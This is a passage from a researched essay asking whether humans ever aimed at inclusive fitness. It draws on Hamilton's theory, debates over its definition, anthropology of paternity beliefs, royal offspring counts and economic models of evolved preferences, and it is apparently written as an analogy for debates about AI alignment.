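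The comment on *Haldane on kin selection, 1955* identifies a further problem with Haldane's view that such genes could spread only in small populations, where most children are fairly close relatives of the rescuer. If the rescuer saves a random child from that population, the child is no more likely than anyone else there to carry the gene. The gene becomes rarer within the population because some rescuers drown. It could still become more common in the species if populations with many rescuers grew faster than others, but this argument relies on competition between groups.

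### What Hamilton added

Frank writes that these earlier analyses hinted at a more general concept, but none expressed it clearly and convincingly. According to *Quantitative genetic versions of Hamilton's rule with empirical applications*, Hamilton showed in his 1963 and 1964 papers that selection can favour costly traits such as altruism, that it maximises a quantity he called inclusive fitness, and that this can happen through interactions with any kind of relative.

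Whether anyone could have had inclusive fitness as a goal depends mostly on whether the quantity had been defined. Fisher or Haldane could have said whether a particular rescue was likely to spread a particular gene, but neither defined a total that a person could try to increase over a lifetime.

Hamilton constructed this total by dividing each effect an animal has on a relative's reproduction into two parts. Suppose an animal enables its half-sister to have four extra offspring. One quarter of this effect, equivalent to one offspring, consists of extra copies of the animal's own genes. The other three quarters consists of genes in the same proportions as in the population, so it cannot make any variant more common relative to other variants. Hamilton called this second part the diluting effect. It slows evolution without changing its direction, which depends only on the first part.

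He then proved that if animals only help their neighbours, the population's average inclusive fitness will always increase. If they also harm one another, selection still pushes roughly towards higher inclusive fitness, but it may overshoot and leave the average lower. The proof assumes that animals mate at random and breed only once, and it is most accurate when selection is slow.

In 1964 Hamilton measured relatedness by the expected share of genes that two animals inherit from common ancestors. He revised the theory in 1970 with the help of an equation by George Price. The new measure of relatedness, which Frank describes, was statistical and amounts to the difference in probabilities that Rubin uses. Relatedness above zero usually comes from common ancestry, but under the new measure altruists who recognised one another and settled together would also count as related. A person who had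 adopted inclusive fitness as a goal in 1965, and worked from a family tree, would have needed to revise the goal in 1970.

The parts of the concept therefore have very different ages.

| Part of the concept | When it became available |
|---|---|
| Counting offspring | Before biology |
| Recognising kin | Before biology |
| Grading kin from close to distant | Before biology; as a number, in the 1920s |
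| Success relative to a population | 1859 in words; early twentieth century in numbers |
| Inheritance through discrete genes | 1866; widely known from 1900 |
| Weighting effects on kin | 1930 for siblings; 1955 as far as cousins; 1963 for all relatives |
| One total, excluding the effects of others | 1964 |
| Relatedness as a statistical measure | 1970 |

The number in the third row is the coefficient of relationship, which the American geneticist Sewall Wright devised to study inbreeding. Hamilton later used it in his own theory.

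### How the idea spread

Hamilton's papers reached specialists first. Gardner (2015) reports in *Hamilton's rule* that the 1963 letter had received more than 700 citations and the 1964 article nearly twenty times as many, which implies roughly 14,000. Woodford (2019), in *Evaluating inclusive fitness*, calls the theory the basis of decades of research on social behaviour. A biologist studying animal societies in the 1980s would have found the theory hard to avoid.

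The best date for the idea reaching general readers is 1976, when Richard Dawkins published *The Selfish Gene*. In it, he explains why help between relatives evolves and credits the insight to Fisher, Haldane and especially Hamilton. Readers can follow his explanation without learning how to calculate an individual's inclusive fitness.

The New York Times (2010) introduced the term inclusive fitness in an article about a dispute among biologists. The article first explained how many gene variants siblings share, and newspapers rarely explain what they expect most readers to know. It is therefore safer to say that anyone who liked popular science could have learned the idea after 1976 than that people in general now know it.

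Surveys that ask whether people accept evolution would not show how many understand inclusive fitness. Someone can accept that humans descend from apes but wrongly believe that selection favours whatever is good for the species. Even people who understand natural selection well may never have considered how much a cousin's reproduction counts, genetically, compared with a brother's.

### Specialists still disagree about the definition

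The dispute that the *Times* reported began with *Evolution of eusociality* (2010), an article in *Nature* by Martin Nowak, Corina Tarnita and E. O. Wilson. Eusocial animals, such as ants and honey bees, live in colonies where some members reproduce and others work. The three argued that inclusive fitness theory had not explained eusociality well. Woodford notes that Wilson had once been one of the theory's main supporters. One reply, *Inclusive fitness theory and eusociality* (Abbot, Abe and colleagues, 2011), had 137 signatories, all biologists.

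Allen, Nowak and Wilson (2013), in *Limitations of inclusive fitness*, quote the signatories' claim that inclusive fitness is "as general as the genetical theory of natural selection itself". They argue that the claim confuses two methods. Hamilton's original method works only when the effects of different individuals add up, and in experiments on microbes the effects of cooperation did not add up.

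The other method applies to any case, but only because it starts from the outcome. It takes each individual's number of offspring and uses statistics to find the costs and benefits that best fit those numbers. Allen and colleagues show how this can mislead, using the example of jealous animals that seek out successful neighbours and attack them. An attack reduces the victim's offspring from five to four and the attacker's from one to none. Victims still have more offspring than average, so the statistics associate having a jealous neighbour with success, and the method classifies the attack as costly cooperation.

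Birch, in *The inclusive fitness controversy*, accepts much of this criticism. He compares the statistical version of Hamilton's rule to the statement that a candidate wins an American presidential election by winning more than 269 votes in the electoral college. That statement is correct and helps to organise the results, but it does not predict or explain who wins. He also agrees that the inclusive fitness of an individual makes strict sense only under strong assumptions, one of which is that the actor alone determines how much good an act does. This assumption can fail when an animal that gives alarm calls shows predators where it is, because it may benefit less from its neighbours' calls as a result.

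Birch's defence is that these complications become negligible when selection acts on very small differences in behaviour. If one animal calls slightly more often than normal for its species, the effects on itself and its neighbours are small, and the effect of their interaction is far smaller. Birch therefore sees inclusive fitness as the standard by which small changes count as improvements while selection gradually builds a complex trait. *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design* likewise says that organisms should appear designed to maximise inclusive fitness when effects are additive. Neither claim means that selection always succeeds, and Birch doubts that organisms generally come close to the maximum.

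The argument was still going on in November 2026, when Wild and West replied to a proposal by Lutz Fromhage and Michael Jennions to replace inclusive fitness in textbooks with "folk inclusive fitness", which counts the help an individual receives as well as the help it gives. Wild and West maintain that the supposed failures of Hamilton's concept come from removing too much of the social environment.

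An exact version of such a disputed quantity would be awkward to adopt as a goal, since nobody could say how to divide the credit for a child whom several relatives had kept alive together. Birch's approximation does not help much, because it concerns slight departures from normal behaviour, and someone who reorganised her whole life around inclusive fitness would depart from normal behaviour enormously.

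The dispute over how to define inclusive fitness is a poor explanation for why people do not pursue it. Many people pursue justice or health, which are at least as hard to define, and some actions would increase inclusive fitness under every definition. For example, a healthy man who could father many more children with little harm to himself or his relatives would increase his inclusive fitness by doing so. Frank observes that biologists who dispute the theory usually make much the same predictions about what will evolve. Most people are clearly not trying to maximise their inclusive fitness, even though the dispute makes it difficult to say exactly what a perfect maximiser would do.

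### Which version of the premise survives

If inclusive fitness means the quantity Hamilton defined, humans lacked the concept while selection was shaping them. What Fisher and Haldane had written earlier about kin barely affects this conclusion. Only a few biologists could have understood it between 1930 and 1964, and a single generation of specialists is far too little for selection to have acted on.

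Those specialists provide a little evidence that someone can understand the selection criterion without adopting it. *The Causes of Evolution* shows that Haldane understood quite well which behaviour selection favours, yet he wrote that humans judge by "a scale of values which is not merely biological". This is only one biologist's remark, and he made it before Hamilton defined inclusive fitness, so he could not yet have aimed for it.

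Before twentieth-century biology, people lacked Hamilton's definition of inclusive fitness, but they had some idea of something like it. They could count their grandchildren and tell a brother from a cousin without knowing about genes. A person who tried to have as many surviving descendants as possible, and helped close relatives when this took little sacrifice, would have come reasonably close to maximising inclusive fitness. The lack of Hamilton's definition therefore cannot explain why most people did not pursue this simpler goal, if indeed they did not.

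## Evidence from anthropology and older societies

### Sahlins on fractions and Dawkins on snails

In *The Use and Abuse of Biology* (1976), the American anthropologist Marshall Sahlins attacked attempts to explain human kinship with Hamilton's theory. He thought biologists were crediting people with arithmetic they could not do. In a passage quoted by Dawkins in *Twelve Misunderstandings of Kin Selection* (1979), Sahlins wrote that few of the world's languages have fractions and that hunter-gatherers generally do not count beyond three, so they could hardly work out that their relatedness to a first cousin is 1/8. He considered the problem even greater for animals, and charged biologists with "a considerable mysticism" for ignoring it.

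Dawkins replied that a snail can grow a shell in a logarithmic spiral, and a spider can spin a web, without the advanced mathematics biologists may need to describe them. Natural selection only has to favour genes that shape the nervous system so that the animal behaves in roughly the right way. Dawkins imagines a bird with the rule "feed anything that squawks inside your nest". This normally leads the bird to feed its own chicks, though cuckoos seem to exploit some such rule. If a young bird stays at home until its parents' next brood hatches, the same rule will make it feed its brothers and sisters without needing any idea of what a sibling is.

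This is a good answer for behaviour. People may help siblings more than cousins simply because they grew up with their siblings and became fond of them. But the bird's rule is only a proxy for fitness, and a person needs some idea of fitness to have it as an explicit goal. Sahlins's point about language is therefore more relevant to explicit goals than to the behaviour he was discussing.

Even so, the lack of fractions would have been only a small handicap. Someone who knew only that a brother counts for more than a cousin would correctly choose to save one brother over three cousins (1/2 against 3/8). They might choose wrongly if there were five cousins (1/2 against 5/8), but people seldom face such choices. Wanting many grandchildren doesn't require fractions. A woman with no word for eleven can still name her grandchildren one by one, match them against her neighbour's and see who has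 more.

Sahlins also claimed that no human society arranges marriage, residence and family duties according to genetic relatedness. This may be true of official rules but not of everything people do. *Extraordinary siblings* describes the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia, who choose their crews by clan, with membership passing from father to child. Clans also govern the first division of the meat. When households later share their portions with one another, however, the paper reports that they follow biological kinship.

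### Knowledge of conception

A man cannot set out to have many descendants unless he believes he helps produce them. Around 1900, anthropologists began to report peoples who apparently did not believe this. Hiatt (1996), in *Conception and misconception*, traces the dispute over these reports to Baldwin Spencer and Frank Gillen's account of the Aranda of central Australia. The Aranda told them that a woman became pregnant when a spirit entered her from a particular place in the landscape, and that sex merely prepared her to receive it. If she had been near a site that belonged to the Witchetty Grub ancestors, the child was a Witchetty Grub spirit, whatever its parents' totems.

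The British anthropologist James Frazer took such statements as proof of ignorance. Andrew Lang, a Scottish writer on folklore, thought the Aranda knew the facts but gave more weight to a doctrine of reincarnation. Both readings had supporters for most of the twentieth century.

Bronisław Malinowski was the most influential believer that some peoples really did not know that sex causes pregnancy. During the First World War he lived in the Trobriand Islands, off New Guinea, and he reported that the men there sincerely thought sex unnecessary for pregnancy. But *Malinowski and Ignorance of Physiological Paternity* (Pulman, 2004) shows that he had already given such ignorance a crucial role in his 1913 book on Australian families, before he went to the islands, and that he could not accept contradiction about it.

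Hiatt describes several anthropologists who contradicted Malinowski. Lloyd Warner, who worked in northern Australia, at first agreed with him, because many Murngin men told Warner that their children had come to them as spirits in dreams. On his second trip, Warner asked some old men what semen was for. They looked at him in disbelief and said that it made babies. Warner decided that they had not mentioned it before because they found the spiritual origin of a child much more interesting.

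Donald Thomson found that women in eastern Cape York, in the far north-east of Australia, used certain plants as contraceptives, believing they kept semen out of the womb. On the western side of the peninsula, people told him that one act of intercourse was not enough to start a pregnancy. Walter Roth had earlier reported that people on the Tully River denied that sex caused pregnancy in humans but accepted that it did in animals.

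Malinowski's supporters discounted Warner's and Thomson's findings because both regions had long had contact with outsiders. The worry is reasonable, but discounting findings for this reason makes the claim of ignorance very hard to refute, since other outsiders have usually reached a people before an anthropologist can question them. Some later reports supported Malinowski. The Murinbata, also in northern Australia, told W. E. H. Stanner that sex was only for pleasure, although even they thought that a woman had to lose her virginity before she could conceive.

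The British anthropologist Edmund Leach revived the argument in his 1967 paper "Virgin Birth", and according to Delaney the debate continued in the journal *Man* until 1975. Leach suspected that some members of the tribes in question did not believe their own denials of paternity, according to *The virgin birth debate* (Edward, 2022). If so, an anthropologist who records the official answer learns about a people's religion but may learn little about what they privately expect to happen after sex.

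Recent fieldwork in the Trobriands cannot fully settle what people there believed in 1915. According to *Malinowski as ancestor*, Trobrianders today do not hold the belief in rebirth that Malinowski described, but he expected such beliefs to vary and change. In *Malinowski magical puzzles*, Mosko discusses spells in which Trobrianders called on ancestral spirits to make village women pregnant. Trobrianders evidently wanted children and tried to have them, whatever they thought about semen's role in conception.

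There is almost no evidence from the much longer period in which selection shaped the human mind. *Chip Off the Old Block* suggests that people of the Old Stone Age probably thought women alone created life. The main support for this is a set of female figurines whose purpose archaeologists can only guess.

### Mistaken theories and miscounted children

Many peoples thus connected sex with birth but explained the connection wrongly, and their mistakes would have misled anyone who tried to maximise descendants. According to Hiatt, some groups in south-eastern Australia held that a child came entirely from its father and that the mother was merely its nurse. On that theory, a man's daughters cannot pass on anything of his, so he would have no reason to count their children, who on average make up half of his grandchildren.

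Some peoples believe that several men can father one child. *Co-father relationships among the Suruí (Paiter) of Brazil* explains that in this belief, which anthropologists call partible paternity, a fetus grows gradually as different men contribute semen to it. The paper counts 61 societies in Greater Amazonia with this traditional belief and only 24 whose members think that each child has a single father. Two men may both help to feed a child as their own, though only one of them can be its biological father. The other is making a mistake from a genetic point of view, but the mother and child may still benefit.

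Men who understand paternity may still be unsure which children are theirs. *The ethics and logistics of field-based genetic paternity studies* links this uncertainty to inheritance. In most societies where property passes through women, husbands have less reason to be confident of paternity, while societies where it passes through men often control women's behaviour strictly. One might read this as a deliberate effort to keep property with genetic relatives.

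The arithmetic makes that less likely. Suppose that each husband fathers a fraction p of his wife's children, and that all the other fathers are different men. A man's average relatedness to his wife's children is then p/2. He and his sister share a mother, but they share a father only with probability p², so his relatedness to his sister's children is 1/8 + p²/8. A man who leaves his goods to his sister's sons therefore favours his closer genetic relatives only if p is below about 0.27, which means that other men fathered more than about 73% of his wife's children. The female line becomes a better choice over many generations, because each father in a male line adds another chance of mistaken paternity, but people are unlikely to plan that far ahead.

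### Blessings, genealogies and heirs

There is plenty of evidence that people wanted descendants. In Genesis, God tells the first humans to be fruitful and multiply, and later promises Abraham as many descendants as there are stars. When Rebekah's family send her off to be married, they wish for her to become the mother of thousands of millions. Hiatt mentions a rite in Western Australia meant to increase sexual desire, whose performers said they wanted to increase the population.

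Genealogies are also evidence of an interest in descent, but they usually follow only one line. Most of those in Genesis run from father to son. Suppose a founder has two sons and two daughters, and so does each of his descendants. He will have 64 great-grandchildren, but only 16 will belong to his lineage if membership passes only through men. The other 48 are just as closely related to him. A person who cared about the lineage would therefore be pursuing something considerably further from inclusive fitness than the number of grandchildren is.

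A custom in Deuteronomy separates the two more sharply. If a man dies without a son, his brother should marry the widow, and her first son will carry on the dead man's name, though genetically the boy is his nephew. In Genesis, Onan is told to do his duty by his brother's widow, but he avoids making her pregnant because the child would not count as his. Genetically, it would have been as much his as any other child he fathered. The story is useful evidence even if the event never happened, because its author plainly expected readers to understand why a man might refuse to father a child who would belong to somebody else's line.

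Inheritance rules are harder to interpret. Leaving an entire estate to the eldest son may sometimes produce more descendants than dividing it. If a farm can support one family but not four, splitting it among four heirs could ruin them all. In a society that allows polygamy, one rich heir may also have far more children than several poorer brothers would have had between them. A man who left everything to his eldest son may therefore have wanted more descendants, or he may have wanted to keep the estate together, and we cannot tell which from the terms of his will.

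*Extraordinary siblings* also discusses a theory that lineages and clans result from a founder's "descendant-leaving strategy". A powerful man's fitness increases if his descendants cooperate more with one another, so he may create customs and values that encourage them to do so for generations. Like Dawkins's account of the bird, the theory requires only that the customs had this effect, not that founders intended it. A founder might have set up the same customs because he wanted obedient sons and a lasting reputation.

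### An emperor with hundreds of children

*Guinness World Records* credited Moulay Ismael, who ruled Morocco from 1672 to 1727, with 888 children, and biologists have argued about whether this was possible. In *The Case of Moulay Ismael*, Oberzaucher and Grammer (2014) relied instead on Dominique Busnot, a French diplomat who visited Morocco in 1704 and reported that the emperor had 600 sons by four wives and 500 concubines. They estimate that, with 600 sons, he would have had about 1,171 children in total, all in his first 32 years on the throne.

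They then tested this number with a computer simulation. The simulation placed each of the 504 women at a point in her monthly cycle, took the chance of conception from three published models, and allowed for pregnancy, breastfeeding, miscarriages and the deaths of children. To reach 1,171, the emperor needed to have sex between 0.83 and 1.63 times a day, depending on the model, which is demanding but possible.

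The best estimate for Moulay Ismael is about 1,171 births by 1704, though it depends on one visitor's figure for the sons. Saadat (2024), in *The offspring sex ratio at birth*, cites *Guinness* for a different version of Busnot's count, with 525 sons and 342 daughters by 1703. Moulay Ismael lived for more than two decades after Busnot's first visit, so his final total may have been higher.

Busnot also reported that midwives suffocated the concubines' daughters at birth. If there were about 570 daughters, most of them presumably died this way. The emperor was extremely rich, and each daughter might have given him several grandchildren. Although he fathered so many children, he would hardly have let nearly half of them be killed if his aim had been to have descendants.

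The size of the harem is also difficult to explain by a wish for children. In the simulation, the number of births stopped rising at between 65 and 110 women, yet the emperor kept about 500. Oberzaucher and Grammer suggest that he may have wanted to keep the rest away from other men. Because fitness is relative, this could still have raised his by reducing the number of children his rivals had. But a ruler might also hoard women to show his power. Moulay Ismael had men killed for looking at his wives, and jealousy explains that at least as well as concern for his genes.

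Fath-Ali Shah, who ruled Persia from 1797 to 1834, is a less extreme case with somewhat better records. Saadat accepts a figure of 260 children, taken from two court historians who may have used the same source. Only 101 of them outlived him, roughly as expected given child mortality in Persia at the time. One of his sons wrote that nobody since Adam had had so many offspring, so having many children was something to boast about, at least at this court. But the British traveller James Morier, who heard that the shah had 65 sons, could not find out how many daughters he had because nobody took account of them. Saadat finds no evidence in the sources that anyone killed newborn girls.

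### Infanticide, celibacy and adoption

Killing or abandoning a newborn does not always reduce the number of a parent's descendants. A mother in a famine might have a two-year-old and a new baby. If she tries to feed both, and each has a 30% chance of surviving, she can expect 0.6 surviving children. If feeding only the older child gives it a 70% chance, she can expect slightly more, 0.7, by giving up the baby. Some infanticide among poor people may have been of this kind. Contraception can similarly help parents space their children so that more of them live, though this reasoning does not apply to the daughters of an emperor.

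Celibacy is stronger evidence that people put other things above descendants. Catholic priests and Buddhist monks and nuns give up having children for their religion. Under Hamilton's rule, a man who would otherwise have had two surviving children must enable his full siblings to have more than four extra ones for his celibacy to increase his inclusive fitness. A landowning family with a son in the Church might benefit from having one fewer heir to provide for, but the benefit would have to be large to offset the children he gave up. Many celibate people also came from families without estates and devoted themselves mainly to strangers.

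Adoption can serve either kin or a family name. Augustus, the first Roman emperor, adopted two of his grandsons as heirs. When both died young, he adopted his stepson Tiberius, who was not a blood relation, but required Tiberius to adopt Germanicus, Augustus's great-nephew. He seems to have wanted to keep power among his relatives if possible and to have an able heir in any case. Childless Romans could adopt grown men with no blood tie, so a house could continue after its founder's descendants had died out. People still adopt unrelated children for different reasons, and *The curious case of Pretty Good human inner/outer alignment* lists adoption among the kind acts by which people knowingly do less for their own genes.

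### Did elites plan for their bloodlines?

Jacob Cannell, a critic of the pessimists' use of evolution, thinks that many people in the past did aim at something like inclusive fitness. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, he quotes the command to be fruitful and multiply, and asks what else could have driven the old nobility, with its talk of bloodlines and legacies. He has also said that advancing their bloodline was arguably the main goal of most nobles throughout most of history. If he is right, humans came quite close to adopting the selection criterion as a goal as soon as they had a rough idea of it.

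Yudkowsky and Soares take the opposite view in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They point out that most tyrants did not try to use their power to have thousands of children. Humans mostly compete for things such as sex, fame and power, which are at best messy proxies for reproductive success.

Thousands of children is too high a threshold. In Oberzaucher and Grammer's simulation, a man who had sex once a day for 32 years had fewer than 1,400 children on average, even under the model most favourable to conception. Before artificial insemination, no ruler could have had many thousands. Hundreds would be a fairer threshold, and very few rulers are known to have had that many. Contemporaries wrote about the families of Moulay Ismael and Fath-Ali Shah because they were so unusual. Many other kings had the means to keep dozens of women but either didn't or had far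 fewer children with them.

A defender of Cannell could answer that a hundred sons are not necessarily better than five. Brothers with equal claims to a throne have often killed one another, and Moulay Ismael's sons fought over his throne for about thirty years. A king who wanted his line to last might sensibly limit the number of claimants. This argument works best for legitimate sons, and does less to explain why rulers took so little interest in having daughters, or why noble families so often excluded illegitimate children, who carry as many of their father's genes as his heirs do. Rich families could also have spent their fortunes on raising as many children as possible in every generation, but they seem more often to have spent them on houses, luxuries and war.

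Cannell is right that a near-concept existed and that people made plans with it in mind. Nobles arranged marriages years ahead, and some of them surely cared about having living descendants as well as about land. But bloodline is much less likely to have been their overriding goal. When they had to choose between preserving a title or family name and having more descendants, they commonly chose the title or name. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore have the better argument about how strong the wish for descendants was, although their own example exaggerates what a tyrant could have achieved. Explaining why selection did not make the wish stronger would require evidence about genes and brains, which royal genealogies do not provide.

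Yudkowsky and Soares also distinguish loving children from caring about genes. They imagine a treatment that replaces all of a child's DNA with other molecular machinery, which protects the child from every illness and leaves their personality unchanged. They expect that most parents would eventually welcome it, though this is a guess and some would certainly object. But nobody in an older society ever had to choose between a child and the child's genes, so even a sincere wish for countless descendants was not a wish to spread DNA.

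### The limits of historical records

Most of this evidence comes from a small and unusual part of humanity. Scribes recorded the children of emperors and the marriages of nobles, but seldom how many grandchildren a ploughman hoped for. They paid less attention to women, whose reasons for wanting children may have been different. Rulers also had a special reason to care about their line because they had a kingdom to leave behind. If we judged all premodern people by their rulers, we would probably overestimate how much people cared about lineage and greatly overestimate how many children a man could hope to have.

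Anthropologists have questioned many ordinary people, which partly corrects for this. But the long dispute about paternity concerned what people thought caused pregnancy, and people can understand that without wanting many children. Priests and kings may praise large families because they want more worshippers or soldiers, so a command to multiply in a religious text does not show how eager people were to obey it.

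The hardest problem is that descendants were useful. Children worked in the fields, supported their parents in old age and tended their graves. Sons inherited the land and kept the family's name and standing. A farmer who prayed for many sons may have wanted any of these things, and would then have acted much as if he wanted descendants for their own sake. To separate the motives, we would need to know whether he would have made sacrifices for grandchildren who lived in a distant country, whom he would never meet and who would never bear his name. Hardly anyone before modern times faced such a choice. Onan came close when he refused to father a child who would have been his by blood but his brother's by name.

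## Evidence from theory

A strong wish for descendants could have evolved only if genes affected how strongly people felt it and those who felt it more strongly left more descendants. Theorists have suggested several reasons why selection did little to strengthen this wish. Most of these reasons would have applied even if prehistoric people had understood inclusive fitness.

### Rewards came before plans

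Yudkowsky's explanation in *Thou Art Godshatter* depends on the order in which mental abilities evolved. Animals learned from rewards for millions of years before any of them could plan far ahead. A young ape cannot work out that eating fatty food now will help it live through the winter and have offspring later, but it eats the food anyway because it tastes good. The pleasure follows the behaviour within seconds, while the effect on reproduction may take years. Selection only has to favour animals that take pleasure in things that usually help them reproduce.

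When our ancestors became able to reason about consequences, they already had a full set of these rewards, and they used the new ability to get more of them. A cleverer ape that likes apples finds better ways to get apples off the tree. Yudkowsky thinks this was a fairly simple change, far simpler than building a mind that aims at inclusive fitness. A human engineer might have scrapped the old rewards, but Yudkowsky thinks natural selection works too slowly for such a redesign. He compares the result to the human retina, which has its wiring in front of the cells that detect light.

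People can plan well for a reward that reduces their fitness, as the Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest in central Africa, probably did with tobacco and cannabis. Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, cites fieldwork from soon after both drugs reached them. Some Efe would walk four and a half hours to a village, work there for two hours and walk back the same day for a supply that would last about twelve hours. Men who smoked heavily gave up chances to earn food and goods, and poorer men were less likely to obtain wives.

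Yudkowsky's explanation does not depend on whether early humans had the concept of inclusive fitness. Even if someone had explained it to them, pleasure and pain would still have driven their planning. The explanation accounts well for our continued liking for sugar. It accounts less well for the fact that a strong wish for descendants did not evolve alongside the older rewards, since selection has evidently been able to add motives. Yudkowsky says, for example, that humans evolved tastes for novelty, elegance and challenge at some point.

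### Carrying out adaptations

Many evolutionary psychologists hold a similar view. LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* quotes John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, who wrote that organisms are "best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers". An adaptation is a feature that spread because it solved a problem a species' ancestors repeatedly faced. Animals act on their adaptations whether or not doing so still increases their fitness.

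In *The Past Explains the Present*, Tooby and Cosmides (1990) attribute the view that animals strive for fitness to a confusion. Natural selection looks rather like a process with a goal, and some parts of the mind do have goals, so people can easily conclude that fitness is one of them.

Tooby and Cosmides use the avoidance of incest as an example. Inbreeding tends to produce unhealthy children, so selection favoured people who did not have sex with their siblings. They think this avoidance works mainly through a simple rule, that people lose sexual interest in anyone they lived closely with in the first years of life, rather than through an idea of kinship together with a dislike of sex with kin. Among our ancestors, these companions were mostly siblings. Israeli communal settlements called kibbutzim raised unrelated children together in small groups from a very early age, and the children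 generally grew up without sexual interest in one another.

The children presumably knew that they were not related, but this did not restore their interest. People have long had a concept of siblings that selection could have used, but it seems to have relied on a cue instead. This is good evidence that something other than a missing concept can keep a motive from being attached to the quantity that matters in evolution.

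Symons argues more generally that human minds do not follow a single deep rule such as "have as many surviving children as possible", because a mind that did could not exist. It would be like a chess program that contained only the instruction to win, which does not specify which move to make.

Computers have since learned chess from not much more than that. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, became extremely good by playing against itself. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a review of the debate about evolution and AI, points out that AlphaZero's built-in simulator gave it unlimited and perfectly reliable information about which games it had won. People get no such information about how their choices affect their reproduction. Someone who chooses a husband or a place to live may find out decades later how many grandchildren she has, but she can't find out how many she would have had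 if she had chosen differently.

Symons is therefore right that a wish for fitness could not have been the whole of a human mind, but it could have been a powerful part of one. A chess program can have both the goal of winning and many rules of thumb about pawns and bishops. Tooby and Cosmides also accept that some adaptations are goal-seeking mechanisms, so we can't infer what goals these mechanisms will have from the general principle that organisms carry out adaptations.

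### Why a planner would still enjoy food

Economists have studied the same puzzle mathematically. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, ask why people value anything besides descendants, given that only descendants count in evolution. In their model, an individual may accept or reject an opportunity, such as a meal that involves some risk. The probability of living to reproduce is p for an individual that accepts and q for one that rejects, so accepting is the better choice whenever p − q is positive. The individual does not know p − q and has only an estimate of it, δ. If it values reproducing at 1 and the act of eating at y, it accepts when

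y + δ > 0.

If its estimates are always right, y should be 0, because any liking for food in itself could only lead to mistakes. But suppose it underrates every meal by 0.10, perhaps because it knows nothing about vitamins and doesn't expect the famine that may come next year. The numbers are only illustrative.

| Meal | True p − q | Estimate δ | Choice if y = 0 | Choice if y = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
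| Fruit on a nearby tree | 0.05 | −0.05 | Rejects, wrongly | Accepts, rightly |
| Fruit with a leopard close by | −0.08 | −0.18 | Rejects, rightly | Rejects, rightly |

A liking of exactly 0.10 corrects the error in both cases. Real errors vary between situations, so no single liking could correct them all, but some liking usually does better than none. Samuelson and Swinkels show that valuing reproduction alone is best for an individual that handles its information flawlessly but, except in special cases, not for one that makes errors.

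One theoretical argument is that evolution could never have produced people who pursued reproduction flawlessly. A person who aimed only at having descendants would need to know, for example, that a random sexual encounter leads to a successful birth about 2% of the time, how this varies with age and health, and what vitamin A does in the body. A few mutations can make people like carrots slightly more, but building such knowledge into a brain would take an enormous number of favorable mutations.

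Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, reach a related conclusion by dividing facts into two groups. Some facts stay the same for thousands of generations, such as that fatty food is a good source of energy, and selection can build these into people's tastes. Others are local, such as where today's food is, and only the individual can discover them. People do best when they use what they discover to satisfy tastes that reflect the stable facts. They mention evidence that people like the smell of partners whose immune systems are compatible with their own. A person can follow this preference without knowing what an immune system is.

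Samuelson and Swinkels also mention an earlier argument by Robson about learning. Someone might eat a thousand meals in a year but have a child only every three or four years. If births were the only reward, she would have far too few to learn which foods were good for her.

The individuals in these models already value descendants, so they have the concept. They don't know how to have more descendants, and that ignorance is enough to make proxies useful. The models are therefore evidence against the idea that humans have proxies mainly because they lacked the concept of fitness.

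These models do not straightforwardly predict indifference to descendants. In Samuelson and Swinkels's model, the individual enjoys eating and also values reproducing. Rayo and Robson's simplest solution is a preference for offspring plus an extra liking for certain actions. They add that one could write the same preferences without mentioning offspring, since the number of offspring depends on actions and circumstances.

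Samuelson and Swinkels's model suggests that the strength of the wish for descendants should depend on how well our ancestors could judge what would bring them more. Only the size of y relative to the value of reproducing affects what the individual does. If its estimates of p − q were worthless, it would do best to ignore them and follow its tastes, and valuing descendants would be of no use to it.

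### Why there is no craving for grandchildren

The exchange under *Thoughts About how RLHF and Related "Prosaic" Approaches Could be Used* is about whether having a concept close to inclusive fitness was enough for selection to make people value inclusive fitness itself. The poster argued that selection could not do this because people knew nothing about inclusive fitness.

A critic objected that early humans could count their grandchildren and compare the number with their neighbours'. The poster answered that the number of grandchildren is only a proxy, and that selection has given people some desire for it. The critic thought this desire much too weak, and argued that if the missing concept had been the real obstacle, selection should have made people plan for as many grandchildren as possible. On introspection, the critic found no such urge. A couple of grandchildren seemed slightly nicer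 than none, but a hundred seemed worse, and the critic's wish to read books had far more influence on an ordinary day. The critic claimed that someone motivated only by the number of their grandchildren would be fitter today, and probably would have been in the distant past.

The claim about the past is doubtful. If Samuelson and Swinkels are right, a person who cared only about grandchildren, and knew as little about nutrition as everyone else, might have eaten badly and died young. A strong wish for grandchildren would more plausibly have helped people who also kept their other motives. One modern person's feelings are also weak evidence about human nature, although the records of rulers and noble families support the same conclusion.

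The critic suggested four obstacles that might have mattered more.

Working out how a friendship might eventually lead to more grandchildren takes time that early humans may have needed for other things. Samuelson and Swinkels also mention the drawbacks of large brains, which use energy, endanger mothers because babies' heads are large, and need a long period of development after birth. But humans already had large brains and used them to plan for mates and status. Planning for grandchildren would have been wasteful at every meal but much less so when choosing a spouse. If the demands of planning had been the main obstacle, we would expect people to live by proxies from day to day and put descendants first in their few most important decisions. Families did think about heirs when arranging marriages, but they often thought more about land and titles. The demands of planning therefore seem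 to be only a small part of the explanation.

The critic wondered whether early humans were clever enough for such long-term plans, but lack of knowledge was probably a greater handicap. A couple determined to have many grandchildren might have had babies as close together as possible and lost more of them than their neighbours did. Where such plans often failed, selection would not have favoured the people who made them. This explains a good deal, but less where the way to have more descendants was obvious, as it was for a rich man who could easily feed another child without understanding nutrition.

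Evolution is path-dependent because it modifies what already exists, and Yudkowsky thinks this is why it kept the old rewards. But a desire for grandchildren does not seem to require a great leap. If people who wanted grandchildren slightly more had slightly more of them, the desire could have grown gradually while everything else stayed in place. Path dependence is therefore a much better explanation of why hunger and lust survived than of why the desire for grandchildren stayed weak.

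Since genes can affect learned concepts only indirectly, the critic thought that not every desire "has a turnable knob". The kibbutz example supports this, as does Symons's point that selection could not have made men respond to a woman's age as such, only to visible features that reliably accompanied it. Adults respond strongly to the sight, sound and smell of a baby, but they cannot see, hear or smell the number of grandchildren they will have in thirty years. The critic's own motives fit this pattern, since they included enjoying the funny ways children misunderstand things and being loved by people in one's care.

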